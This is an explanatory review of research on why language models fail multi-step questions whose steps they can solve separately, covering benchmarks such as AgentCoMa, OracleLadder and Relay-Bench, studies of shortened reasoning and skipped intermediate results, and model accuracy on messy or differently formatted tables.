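The models also fail differently than they do on older tests. When 16 representative models failed a compound question in AgentCoMa, they had solved both steps separately in about three quarters of cases, and the larger models among them had done so in 83%. On Bamboogle, a test of two-hop factual questions, more than 80% of failures involved a step that the model also failed when given it separately.

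Alazraki and colleagues think the gap comes from mixing two kinds of reasoning. As further evidence, they tested the models on MultiArith, a 2015 set of school problems with two arithmetic steps, each about as easy as the arithmetic in AgentCoMa. The average gap across the 16 models was less than 1 point. But MultiArith had been public for a decade, so the models may have seen its questions, or many like them, in training. Even so, two of the 16 had gaps of more than 5 points. QVQ 72B, for example, got both steps right in 96.7% of cases and the whole question right in 87.8%.

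Compositional GSM also suggests that a gap can appear without mixing kinds of reasoning, since both questions in each pair are school arithmetic. The pairs are much longer than MultiArith's questions, because a single GSM8K question already takes two to eight steps. So models seem to be able to lose accuracy either when the steps differ in kind or when there are many of them. A question about Alder's accounts has both features, which is a reason to expect a loss there too, although neither experiment measures it.

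### Other explanations for the AgentCoMa gap

Grading errors could account for at most a few points of this gap. The researchers scored the numerical answers by exact match but used GPT-4o to grade the answers to the choice questions. If GPT-4o were too generous, the models would look better at the first step than they are. An expert graded 200 of the same answers without seeing GPT-4o's grades and agreed with 94% of them. When they disagreed, GPT-4o was more lenient about as often as it was stricter.

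A more serious problem is that the compound question contains numbers that the choice question leaves out. Alazraki and colleagues added these irrelevant numbers to the choice questions and retested the 16 models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.1% to 62.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 93.9% to 91.7%. These scores lower the product baseline to about 53% for the small model and 88% for the large one. Distraction by the numbers might therefore explain about 15 points of the small model's 35-point gap, but only 2 of the large model's 17.

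The limit on answer length may also have lowered some models' scores. Alazraki and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). This is plenty for two easy steps, but models trained to reason at length can write far more, and they may need more room for a compound question than for either part. When Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a limit of 4,096 tokens on much harder problems, it reached the limit before answering in 54% of its unaided attempts. The 2,048-token limit is unlikely to explain the gap for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not normally reason at such length, but it makes the figures for reasoning models less certain.

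The gap does not seem to depend on the prompt. All the models saw two worked examples and explained their steps before answering. When Alazraki and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes a model write out its own follow-up questions and answer them one by one, the average gap fell only from 29 to 27 points. The order of the steps may not matter much either. On 30 extra questions with the arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7% and 70.0% on the two separate steps and 36.7% on the combined questions, but that last score represents only 11 correct answers.

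Llama 3.3 70B made one such error on a question about a fitness app that awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. The user has run alone every morning for a week, played two soccer matches and four basketball games, and run one marathon. When asked only which events qualify, the model correctly left out basketball, noting that it has two teams of five. In the compound question, which also required counting the medals, it decided that basketball reached 20 athletes because there are "multiple matches per session", and awarded 7 medals instead of 3.

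To look for an explanation, Alazraki and colleagues identified the neurons (the small computing units of a network) that contribute most to each answer in two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and GeneralReasoner 4B. The compound questions shared 39% of these neurons with the arithmetic questions in Llama and 54% in GeneralReasoner, but only 3% and 10% with the choice questions. The researchers conclude that the models treat a compound question as pure arithmetic.

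A simpler explanation for the overlap may be that the compound and arithmetic questions are so similar. In the garage example, they have almost the same wording and the same answer, 5, while the answer to the choice question is a list of tools. Because the method measures how neurons contribute to the correct answer, the compound question should resemble the arithmetic one even in a model that combined the steps perfectly. Choice questions with numerical answers would make a better comparison.

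The other two analyses are suggestive at best. Llama 3.1 8B gave slightly less attention to the question's text on compound questions (70.8%) than on the choice questions (71.5%) or the arithmetic ones (72.2%). These differences are statistically significant but very small compared with a 35-point gap. The text of the compound questions was also less predictable to the models, by a measure that researchers use to guess what was in a model's training data. This fits the idea that such questions are rare in training, but Alazraki and colleagues did not test whether training on more of them would close the gap.

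### Revealing the solved steps one at a time

Separate component questions show that a model can do each step, but not where it goes wrong in the compound question. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) tried to locate the failure by giving the tested model progressively more of the solution. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, first splits a question into steps and solves them. It then rewrites the question several times, with the first step already done, then the first two, and so on until only the last step is left. *STaD* keeps a question only if the stronger model answers every version correctly.

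An and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K question about how much Janet earns each day by selling eggs. The solver has to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the eggs she has, and multiply the remainder by the price. If a model fails the original question and still fails when told how many eggs she uses, but answers correctly when also told how many are left, they infer that it can do the multiplication alone but not in combination with the subtraction.

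The method shows that the error occurs at the subtraction, but not that combining the steps causes it. The model might fail the same subtraction even when asked it alone. Ruling this out requires asking the subtraction as a separate question with the same numbers, as AgentCoMa does with its arithmetic step.

An and colleagues applied the method to six small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without help, the models scored 78% to 94% on GSM8K, 18% to 46% on a test of calculations with dates and times, and 25% to 46% on hard mathematics problems. Help raised scores on all three tests, with the largest gains on the last two. Part of these gains could be luck, because a model gets credit if it succeeds on any of the rewritten versions. But the revealed answers clearly mattered, because accuracy in three models dropped from 100% to about 12% when An and colleagues replaced those answers with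 uninformative text.

They also scored each skill separately. In their version of GSM8K, one of the ten most common skills is "extracting quantitative data from text", and the models scored only 11% to 29% on it. Yet the same models solved most of the complete problems, which they could hardly have done without getting the numbers out of the text. More likely, the separate questions lacked context that the full problem supplies, or the scoring was too strict about the form of the answer. Component scores can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better, so a composition gap is reliable only if the component questions are sound.

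In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published OracleLadder, a test with a related design that gives models roadmaps of intermediate goals. One of their models, a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained further, solved 96 of 354 competition-style problems without help, 123 with the right roadmap, and 140 when it was also given the answers to the goals. To check whether any longer prompt would help as much, they also gave models roadmaps from unrelated problems, and with these the same model solved only 78. So some of its failures came from not knowing which steps to take.

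The remaining failures bear on premise 3. Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Every model had problems where it solved each tested goal separately but never solved the whole problem at any level of help. These made up 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, and were the largest category of failure for all six. GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and flagged 22% to 29% of them as grading errors, such as a correct answer in a form that the grading program could not read. Without the flagged cases, the category covers 24% to 37% of the problems.

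### Were the problems chosen to produce the result?

One objection to these percentages is that Wang and colleagues selected the 354 problems for the same gap they then measured, between solving each goal and solving the whole problem. They kept a problem only if Qwen3-8B-Base failed it in all eight attempts but solved each tested goal at least once. Qwen3-8B-Base is also one of the six tested models and the starting point for two of the others.

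They reply that the choice of screening model makes little difference to how the models rank. They repeated the screening with each of the six models in turn, and the rankings mostly agreed. But they did this within the same 354 problems, so repeating the screening cannot undo the original selection. Similar rankings also don't answer the objection, which is about how common these failures are rather than which model has more of them.

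Selection inflated the percentages of composition failures, but it could not have created all the cases. Wang and colleagues started with 1,024 problems that had valid roadmaps. Depending on the model, between 118 and 171 of the 354 selected problems fell into the composition category. Even if the models had no such failures on the other 670, the category would cover 12% to 17% of the 1,024, or roughly 8% to 13% after removing the flagged grading errors.

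Wang and colleagues also ran the test on two other sets of problems, without requiring that the model could solve the parts. They found no composition gaps in 35 problems from MATH500, a standard mathematics test, and one in 38 from AIME, an American school competition. These low counts don't strongly support the objection, because a problem can only count as a composition gap if the model solves every goal in its roadmap. The new roadmaps had about five goals per problem instead of two, and the model, Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off, solved every goal on none of the MATH500 problems and only one of the AIME problems, which was the composition gap. We can therefore learn little from these results about how often a model fails after solving all the parts, but they do show that the size of the category depends heavily on which problems and roadmaps a researcher uses.

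A more serious problem is that the composition category seems to include many failures with other causes. Two members of the team examined 100 problems that the further-trained Qwen model had failed at every level of help. They judged that 50 had roadmaps with a missing step, 26 had faulty reference answers, 5 were beyond the model's ability, 1 had a goal that made no sense by itself, and only 18 were genuine failures to combine steps. If the 100 are typical of the 189 problems that this model never solved, genuine failures make up about 10% of the 354, compared with the 47% in its composition category. Removing grading errors doesn't correct for this, because the problems with missing roadmap steps remain.

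When the same model got eight new attempts at each level of help, it solved 11 of the 18 problems at least once. Wang and colleagues later gave all the intermediate answers to two other models and graded the responses by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all of them. Five of the problems had defective reference answers.

The one case in OracleLadder that survived every check was a problem about an area. Qwen3-8B found both intermediate answers correctly in eight out of eight attempts. When given both answers, it still failed the full problem eight times, answering 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight attempts, so the information was sufficient. OracleLadder therefore shows that a model can have all the intermediate answers it needs and still repeatedly fail to combine them. It doesn't give a reliable estimate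 of how often this happens. AgentCoMa is better evidence on that, because its questions weren't selected for a model's failures.

### What is known about stronger models

The downloadable models in these four experiments are all based on releases from 2025 or earlier. Alazraki and colleagues give preliminary results in an appendix for eight OpenAI and Google models that are available only as a service. These models scored 68% to 94% on the choice, 60% to 98% on the arithmetic and 28% to 72% on the compound questions.

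These results are less uniform than those for the 61 downloadable models. Alazraki and colleagues do not report how often the eight models got both steps right, so only the product baseline is available. Seven models scored 3 to 30 points below it, and one scored 13 points above it. The OpenAI models answered only 60 early questions, so a score near 70% could be off by 12 points in either direction. The larger shortfalls are still hard to attribute to chance. For example, one model scored 94% and 98% on the separate steps but 67% on the combined questions.

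*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) is a harder test for newer models. It strings together 2 to 13 subproblems from fields such as coding, mathematics, web search and general knowledge, so that the final answer depends on all of them. It has no separate scores for the subproblems. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort setting, solved 13 of the 30 private problems (43.3%). It did better than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the three models averaged 33.3%. All three could search the web and run code.

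This result shows that leading models of spring 2026 often failed long chains of tasks, but not that chaining caused more errors than the models would make on the same tasks separately. Swayne says the subproblems have high pass rates on their own, but does not report those rates. The published example has seven parts. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each part right, it would solve the whole problem 48% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's score. Because the test had only 30 problems, GPT-5.5's true rate could be from about 27% to 61%.

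Other features of Relay-Bench lower the scores. Swayne made problems longer when models solved them, which selects for failure much as OracleLadder's screening does. Some prompts include thousands of characters of irrelevant text and replace every word with a code that the model must look up. Only 50 of the 90 responses contained an answer that the scoring program could read, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused four encoded problems outright. Users would care about these failures, but a refusal doesn't show that a model failed to combine steps. If Swayne also reported results for each subproblem run separately, readers could tell how much of the remaining shortfall exceeds what accumulated errors on the individual subproblems would produce.

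## Why a model may fail at steps it can do alone

AgentCoMa showed that a model can fail a compound question even when it gets both steps right separately. Researchers have suggested that a model may reason less about each step when it has more to do, jump to an answer without working out an intermediate result, or follow a familiar pattern that does not fit the question. Each explanation has some experimental support, but most of the experiments used material quite unlike company filings.

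### Less reasoning for each step

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, examined how this reasoning changes when one prompt contains several tasks. They picked tasks that a model solved alone in three out of three attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them, unchanged, into a single prompt. They measured single-task accuracy in fresh runs, so that tasks the model had first solved by luck would not exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

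Accuracy fell on six of the eight question sets. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when it received ten tasks at once from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To see how much reasoning each task received, Li and colleagues labelled the tasks Q01, Q02 and so on, and told seven downloadable models to name the label whenever they turned to a task. They then counted the tokens that followed each label. With k tasks in the prompt, the reasoning per task shrank roughly like this:

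tokens for a task in the group / tokens for the same task alone ≈ k^m

The median value of m was −0.54. Since 10^−0.54 is about 0.29, a model given ten tasks at once uses about 29% of its usual tokens on each. Its total output is therefore about 2.9 times what it would write for one task, rather than ten times. Models differ a lot. For Qwen3.8 27B, the median was −0.15, so it uses 71% of its usual tokens on each of ten tasks.

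Tasks that need long reasoning failed first, although they lost no larger a share of their tokens than other tasks did. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on an easy task that needs 200, and 10,000 on a hard task that needs 6,000. If both outputs shrink to 29% of their length, the easy task gets 290 tokens, which is still enough, but the hard task gets 2,900, less than half of what it needs.

The context window, which limits the combined length of the prompt and the answer, does not explain these results, because most responses used less than a quarter of it, and in most of the question sets fewer than 1% reached the limit. Li and colleagues also gave the models single tasks and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached when the tasks were grouped in one prompt. Accuracy again fell most on the tasks that need long reasoning, even though the prompt contained no other tasks. The losses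 were larger than in the groups, so cutting reasoning off partway seems to hurt accuracy more than reasoning briefly from the start.

There is less evidence about Claude Opus 5, because Li and colleagues did not measure its reasoning on each task. When they put all the GPQA-Diamond questions, including those the model sometimes fails, into random groups of six, it wrote only 18% fewer tokens per question and its score fell by 0.9 points.

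The tasks in this study also did not depend on one another's answers, and all the tasks in a prompt came from the same set of questions. The result may therefore not apply to a chain of steps like the one in the Alder question. A model might treat the whole chain as one task and reason about it at full length, or the steps may be too easy for the effect to matter. Accuracy did not generally fall on simple factual questions or on yes-or-no questions that need a few everyday inferences, and most models did slightly better on these two sets when the questions were grouped.

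Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used conditions somewhat closer to work with documents. They gave five models the same problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange with a user, or next to a second problem. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the problem was not alone. The drop in accuracy varied widely. With the Shakespeare passage, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less on GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less after an unrelated exchange but lost only 0.9 points.

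Models mostly cut the reasoning that comes after they have found an answer. With the Shakespeare passage, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer to a math problem only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point, where models usually check their work, shrank by 36%. Models still shortened their reasoning when asked for maximum effort.

Extra text also does harm in ways other than shortening a model's reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, to keep reasoning at nearly its normal length when the prompt contained irrelevant text. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question, it wrote 91% as much as it did without them, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Distraction may be a separate cause, as it seemed to be in Compositional GSM. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of 38 models on a graduate economics exam, a red herring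 reduced accuracy as much for models that reason by default as for models that cannot reason before answering.

### Skipped intermediate results

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's numbers into a score for every possible next token. A model that answers immediately has to do all the steps of a question inside these layers, without writing down intermediate results. Khandelwal and Pavlick investigated whether models compute these intermediate results.

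Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which applies the model's final operation to the numbers in each layer to rank possible outputs. Suppose the question is when the director of the film *Cape Fear* was born. If "Martin Scorsese" ranks near the top halfway through the layers and "1942" ranks near the top later, the model has probably found the director first and then his birth year. They scored the intermediate result as one divided by its rank, so tenth place gets 0.1, and took the highest score in any layer.

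The most detailed analysis covers Llama 3 3B, a small model. When it had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, there was almost no trace of the director, even when the year was right. Few cases were in between, with 82% of the examples scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on how strongly the intermediate answer appeared.

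The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, but a second method of reading the layers gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick also took the model's internal numbers for one question, at the point where the trace was usually strongest, and copied them into the model as it answered another. In the translation tasks, this pushed its answer toward the word from the first question, so the model was using the intermediate result in those tasks. The effect was weaker in other tasks.

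However, skipping the intermediate result does not seem to be the main reason for wrong answers. Across the 12 tasks with enough data, the strength of the intermediate result's trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. The traces looked weaker on average when the model failed, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mostly to the mix of tasks. In several tasks, the intermediate result was clearly present in examples the model got wrong.

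Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for such failures. They trained a small eight-layer model on invented facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts as part of two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model kept failing, even though it had learned both facts.

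In both cases, the lower layers found B correctly. But when the model learned a fact separately, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only had to turn the result into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up C from B. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to do this, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. Their model was tiny and its facts were strings of symbols, so the experiment shows how the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in a commercial model.

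Writing down the intermediate result should help, because the model can then read it as new input and use all its layers for the next step. Consistent with this, o4-mini, which reasons before answering, had a lower failure rate than GPT-4o (18% against 49%). The two models may differ in other ways, but Yu and colleagues also found that letting a given model reason step by step cut its failures three- to fivefold on questions about dates when it knew the individual facts.

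These results mostly concern facts that a model has to recall, whereas the Alder question supplies its facts in documents, which makes a large difference. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested large downloadable models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their reasoning switched off. The models answered 100% of two-hop questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall them, even though they could recall each fact separately.

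When the facts were in the prompt, Kimi still answered only 29% of six-hop questions, compared with 99% of three-hop ones. The form of the facts also mattered. When Detkov and colleagues described a network as a list of connected points, the three models could almost always name a neighbor of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

Smaller models can fail on much shorter inputs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on a two-hop question that fits into seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and the question. Guessing would score 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the facts.

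### Matching familiar patterns

An older explanation is that models reuse fragments of solutions from their training examples instead of learning a general procedure. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for it, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

"Faith and Fate" describes each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which each value is a point and arrows show which values it depends on. For example, to multiply 7 by 49, first multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then 7 times 4 is 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The length of the longest path through the graph is the number of steps that have to be done one after another.

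GPT-4 solved only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when they trained it to write out every step. Parts of the calculations it got right had appeared in the training examples more often than parts of those it got wrong. This correlation doesn't prove that seeing them more often helped, since common calculations may also be easier.

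The errors fall into three types. In a local error, the model starts with correct values but miscalculates, such as by writing 7 × 9 = 62. In a propagation error, it calculates correctly from a value that is already wrong. In a restoration error, it gets the right value from a wrong calculation. When the models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, which the training examples did not include, 82.3% of their correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. These models evidently did not always derive their answers from the steps they wrote.

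Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, which Dziri and colleagues took as a sign that models can do single steps but fail to combine them. I would expect the same pattern from ordinary accumulation, though, because one early mistake can make every later value wrong even if the model does the later steps correctly.

 

Their theoretical argument also concerns accumulation. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, c the chance that a wrong value becomes right again at the next step, and sₙ the chance that the value after n steps is right. The value can be right because it was right before and the model made no mistake, or because it was wrong and the model recovered:

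sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

As the number of steps grows, this limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps (ε) and recovers in 0.1% (c), its accuracy on very long problems cannot stay above about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery happens only by chance and is therefore rare. But if a model checked its work and recovered half the time, the limit would be about 98%.

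Later models have done much better than these experiments suggested. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number next to each, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. This task is fairly close to adding up figures from a table. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

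When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers earlier in a conversation, models without reasoning made more mistakes afterward, but Qwen3 models with reasoning did not. This difference matters more to someone who asks a series of questions about the same filing than to someone who asks only one, because one mistake is usually enough to make a single answer wrong.

However, long sums repeat the same two operations, so they do not show that a model can handle an unfamiliar combination. Some evidence suggests that familiarity still matters, at least for small models. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that combine a certain number of facts. Its failures on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 points, depending on the training version, but the improvement carried over only weakly to questions with numbers of facts left out of the training. The neuron analysis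 in AgentCoMa, which suggested that models treat a compound question as pure arithmetic, would also fit this explanation.

### The Birch and Alder question under each explanation

On the Alder question, a model that reasons too briefly may copy North's 2023 revenue from the table, skip the check that would have turned up the footnote, and answer 20%. A model that follows the usual pattern for growth questions may compare two neighboring figures in the same row and also get 20%. A model that never works out which segment Birch bought may use the one that Alder's report discusses most, and may still get the right answer if that segment is North.

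A tester could separate these causes by taking a model that reliably answers each component question and changing one thing at a time. Suppose Alder's table also has a South segment, whose revenue grew by 10%.

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reasoning per step | Ask only for North's restated 2023 revenue, but stop the reasoning at the length this step received in the compound question | The model answers 4,200 instead of 4,000 |
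| Skipped intermediate result | Change document B so that Birch bought South | The model does not change its answer to 10% |
| Familiar pattern | Ask by what percentage North's 2023 revenue was below its 2024 revenue | The model divides by the 2023 figure and answers 26.0% instead of 20.6% |
| Distraction | Delete the other segments and all unrelated text | The model stops missing the footnote |

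Models also tend to reason longer when a prompt contains less irrelevant text, so deleting text may help even if it wasn't distracting the model. To check, the tester could repeat the distraction test with the reasoning limited to its original length. If the model still finds the footnote, the deleted text was probably distracting it. If not, the model more likely missed the footnote originally because its reasoning was shorter.

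## Why one score for reading tables says little about other tables

The tests proposed above for the Alder question assume that the model reliably answers each component question. Whether it reliably answers the table question depends on the table. A model that finds North's revenue in a table of five rows may miss it in one with sixty rows, two levels of headings and a page of notes, even when finding that figure is the whole task.

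Accuracy can vary widely within a single test. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, used language models to generate 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in technical standards for mobile networks, and had specialists check them. Each model received the right table with each question. The most accurate one, Qwen3-32B, chose the right answer 91.2% of the time, but its accuracy depended on the question and the table:

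| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Look up a value | 94.7 |
| Calculate | 93.3 |
| Count | 92.4 |
| Compare values | 86.6 |
| Aggregate several values | 81.7 |
| Apply several criteria | 62.5 |
| Small table (up to 5 rows and 4 columns) | 100.0 |
| Large table (over 20 rows or 8 columns) | 88.0 |
| Table with grouped rows | 89.5 |

The low score on questions with several criteria may come from misread cells rather than from difficulty combining steps. Such a question can require a model to check many cells, and a model that reads each one correctly 94.7% of the time will read eight or nine in a row correctly only about 61% to 65% of the time. The rows of the table also overlap, so if most questions with several criteria are about large tables, for example, the same errors lower both scores.

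### Merged headings, units and footnotes

Suppose Alder's report prints its segment results like this:

```
In thousands of dollars
+---------+-------------------+-------------------+
|         |      Revenue      | Operating profit  |
| Segment |  2023   |  2024   |  2023   |  2024   |
+---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
| North   |  4,200* |  5,040  |   420   |   630   |
| South   |  3,000  |  3,300  |   300   |   360   |
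+---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
* Restated as 4,000
```

"Revenue" and "Operating profit" are merged cells that each cover two columns. CSV, which stores a table as lines of values separated by commas, has no way to record this. Neither does standard Markdown, a simple text format that separates cells with vertical bars. A program that converts the table to one of these formats may write each merged heading once and go straight on to the next, which moves "Operating profit" one column to the left:

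| | Revenue | Operating profit | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 |
| North | 4,200 | 5,040 | 420 | 630 |
| South | 3,000 | 3,300 | 300 | 360 |

If a user now asks for North's operating profit in 2024, a model that reads straight down will find a column labelled both "Operating profit" and "2024" and answer with the revenue, 5,040, instead of the profit, 630. A converter can avoid this mislabelling by repeating each heading over every column it covers. HTML, the language of web pages, can record the merged cells directly but takes more space.

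*LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) tested five models on 1,089 artificial tables with increasingly complex structures. Accuracy fell when merged cells appeared, and again when headings had several levels. But the tables also grew, from an average of about 6 rows and 3 columns just before merged cells appeared to 9 rows and 7 columns with multi-level headings, so size could explain part of the drop.

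Surprisingly, Markdown and CSV did about as well as HTML, with all three averaging between 80.8% and 81.2%. The choice of questions may have hidden a difference, because Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both gave the reference answer. This probably removed many questions that depend on complicated headings.

Models can also make errors by overlooking units or footnotes. A model that overlooks "in thousands of dollars" will give North's 2024 revenue as $5,040 instead of $5.04 million. It can still calculate the growth rate correctly, because the unit cancels out, but a model that misses the footnote will get the growth rate wrong too. Ezzakri and colleagues found notes in 38.3% of the 2,220 tables they collected. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues report accuracy separately for questions that depend on a note or a unit, so their results don't show how often models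 miss one.

### Longer and wider tables

A small model can get most sums right on short tables and almost none on longer ones. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, asked models to add up figures from tables of different lengths. Qwen2.5 7B was right 57% of the time when the tables took up about 1,000 tokens, 12.5% at 4,000 and 1.5% at 8,000. Longer tables hurt GPT-4o-mini much more on sums, which require many cells, than on looking up a single entry. Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 38% to 15% on sums but only from 70% to 64% on lookups.

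Newer models do far better. Wolff and Hulsebos adapted their questions from a 2024 benchmark about databases of several related tables. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report results on an updated version in *TQA-Bench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% to 97% of the questions correctly at every length, including databases of 32,000 to 48,000 tokens, while GPT-5.1 fell from 87% on the shortest databases to 74% on the longest. Length therefore no longer lowers the best model's accuracy on this test, but another model's score on short tables can still be a poor guide to its score on long ones.

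Tables can also be long because their cells contain free text. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of research grants and basketball games that average 45 rows and about 23,000 tokens. One question asks how many days after Monday the Celtics played in New York. The model has to find the games in New York, read their summaries to see which one involved the Celtics, and then look up that game in the column of days.

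As the tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, accuracy fell steadily for the three models in this comparison, and most sharply beyond 35,000 to 50,000 tokens. All the tables fit well within the models' input limits. But the longer tables held different data from the shorter ones, and the grant tables were much longer on average than the basketball tables. Subject probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because models scored about the same on grants and basketball overall.

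Abhyankar and colleagues also presented the same facts from 100 basketball tables in different forms. The original tables mixed columns with free text. When models wrote programs to find the answer, most did better than on the originals if the text was turned into columns, but when they reasoned in words, they did better if the columns were turned into sentences.

When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80% on WikiTableQuestions, a 2015 test that uses short Wikipedia tables, but only 44% to 47% on RUST-BENCH. (The paper's text gives the RUST-BENCH scores as 20% to 30%, but its detailed results show the higher figures.) The two tests differ in length, subject, structure and type of question, so this comparison can't show which difference matters most.

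Width may be a bigger problem than length when a model writes code to process a table. *CITBench* (Nan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models clean, match, extend and reorganize tables. GPT-5.2 scored 80.73 out of 100 on tables of modest size and 67.81 on wide ones, while Qwen3-14B dropped from 62.43 to 38.90. Scores on tables that were large but not wide were in between.

Nan and colleagues think models lose track of which values belong to distant headings. A simpler possibility, which I would add, is that each extra column may need its own name, format and rule, while a program that can process ten rows can usually process ten thousand. The scoring may also penalize wide tables more, because a result with the wrong number of rows or columns gets zero.

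### Missing values, duplicate rows and reordered columns

Test tables are usually tidier than the ones people work with. Wolff and Hulsebos made some of theirs messier by removing a needed value, repeating rows or shuffling columns. Here is how accuracy changed for two small models:

| Change to the table | Question | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Sum | 16 → 8 | 13 → 16 |
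| Missing value | Average | 17 → 11 | 11 → 19 |
| Duplicate rows | Sum | 41 → 20 | 30 → 31 |
| Duplicate rows | Average | 36 → 17 | 36 → 20 |
| Shuffled columns | Sum | 41 → 30 | 30 → 28 |
| Shuffled columns | Average | 36 → 28 | 36 → 32 |

Duplicates did the most damage, although Qwen2.5's sums were unaffected. Shuffling columns usually mattered less, but it still cost Llama 11 points on sums.

The results for missing values are harder to interpret because the reference answers treat a missing value as zero, so the average of 10, a blank and 20 is 10. Many analysts would leave out the blank and answer 15, which would count as wrong. The rule for duplicates is also debatable, since two identical rows in a list of sales could be two separate sales.

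A user would want the model to point out missing values and duplicate rows. On the questions about sums and averages, the two models mentioned a missing value in 44% to 51% of their answers, but duplicates in only 6% to 27%. An analyst who asks either model to add up a column with repeated rows would therefore usually get no warning, whether or not the total was right.

### HTML, Markdown and CSV

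A model can give a different answer when the same table is shown in a different format. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on about 100 examples from each of ten table datasets, showing each example in 35 ways. They used seven formats, with the table either unaltered or changed in one of four ways, such as by shuffling its rows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between a model's best and worst scores on the same example averaged 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, and 0.51 for Mixtral 8x7B.

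Yet no table format was consistently best, and changing the format moved a model's overall score by at most 0.06. The overall score can stay nearly the same while individual answers change, because a format that helps on one question may hurt on another. For example, a model that answers one question correctly only in HTML and another only in Markdown scores 50% on the pair in either format, even though the format determines which question it gets right.

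The difference between best and worst scores also makes models look less stable than a user would usually find them. A model that answers a question correctly in 34 of the 35 versions still gets the maximum difference of 1 for that question.

Other tests do have a best format, but it differs between them. Qiu and colleagues compared four formats on three small models and found that Markdown was usually best. In TeleTables, HTML was best for most models, while Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. Pictures of the tables did worse there. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2% with pictures and 85.6% with HTML. Anyone choosing a format therefore has to test it with their own model and tables.

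### Choosing an answer or writing one

Some of these scores are high partly because the tests are multiple choice. For questions with numerical answers, TQA-Bench creates three wrong options by multiplying the correct answer by 0.25, 2 and 3. For the Alder question, the options would be 6.5%, 26%, 52% and 78%. A model that missed the footnote and calculated 20% would probably choose 26%, the closest option, and get full marks.

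Wolff and Hulsebos removed the multiple-choice options and had another model judge whether the written answers were right. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by about 30 points on averages and 60 points on subtraction. They had also reworded some questions, so removing the options may not explain the whole drop. The judge's mistakes can't explain much of it, because the judge wrongly rejected only 4.2% of correct answers in a check against human markings.

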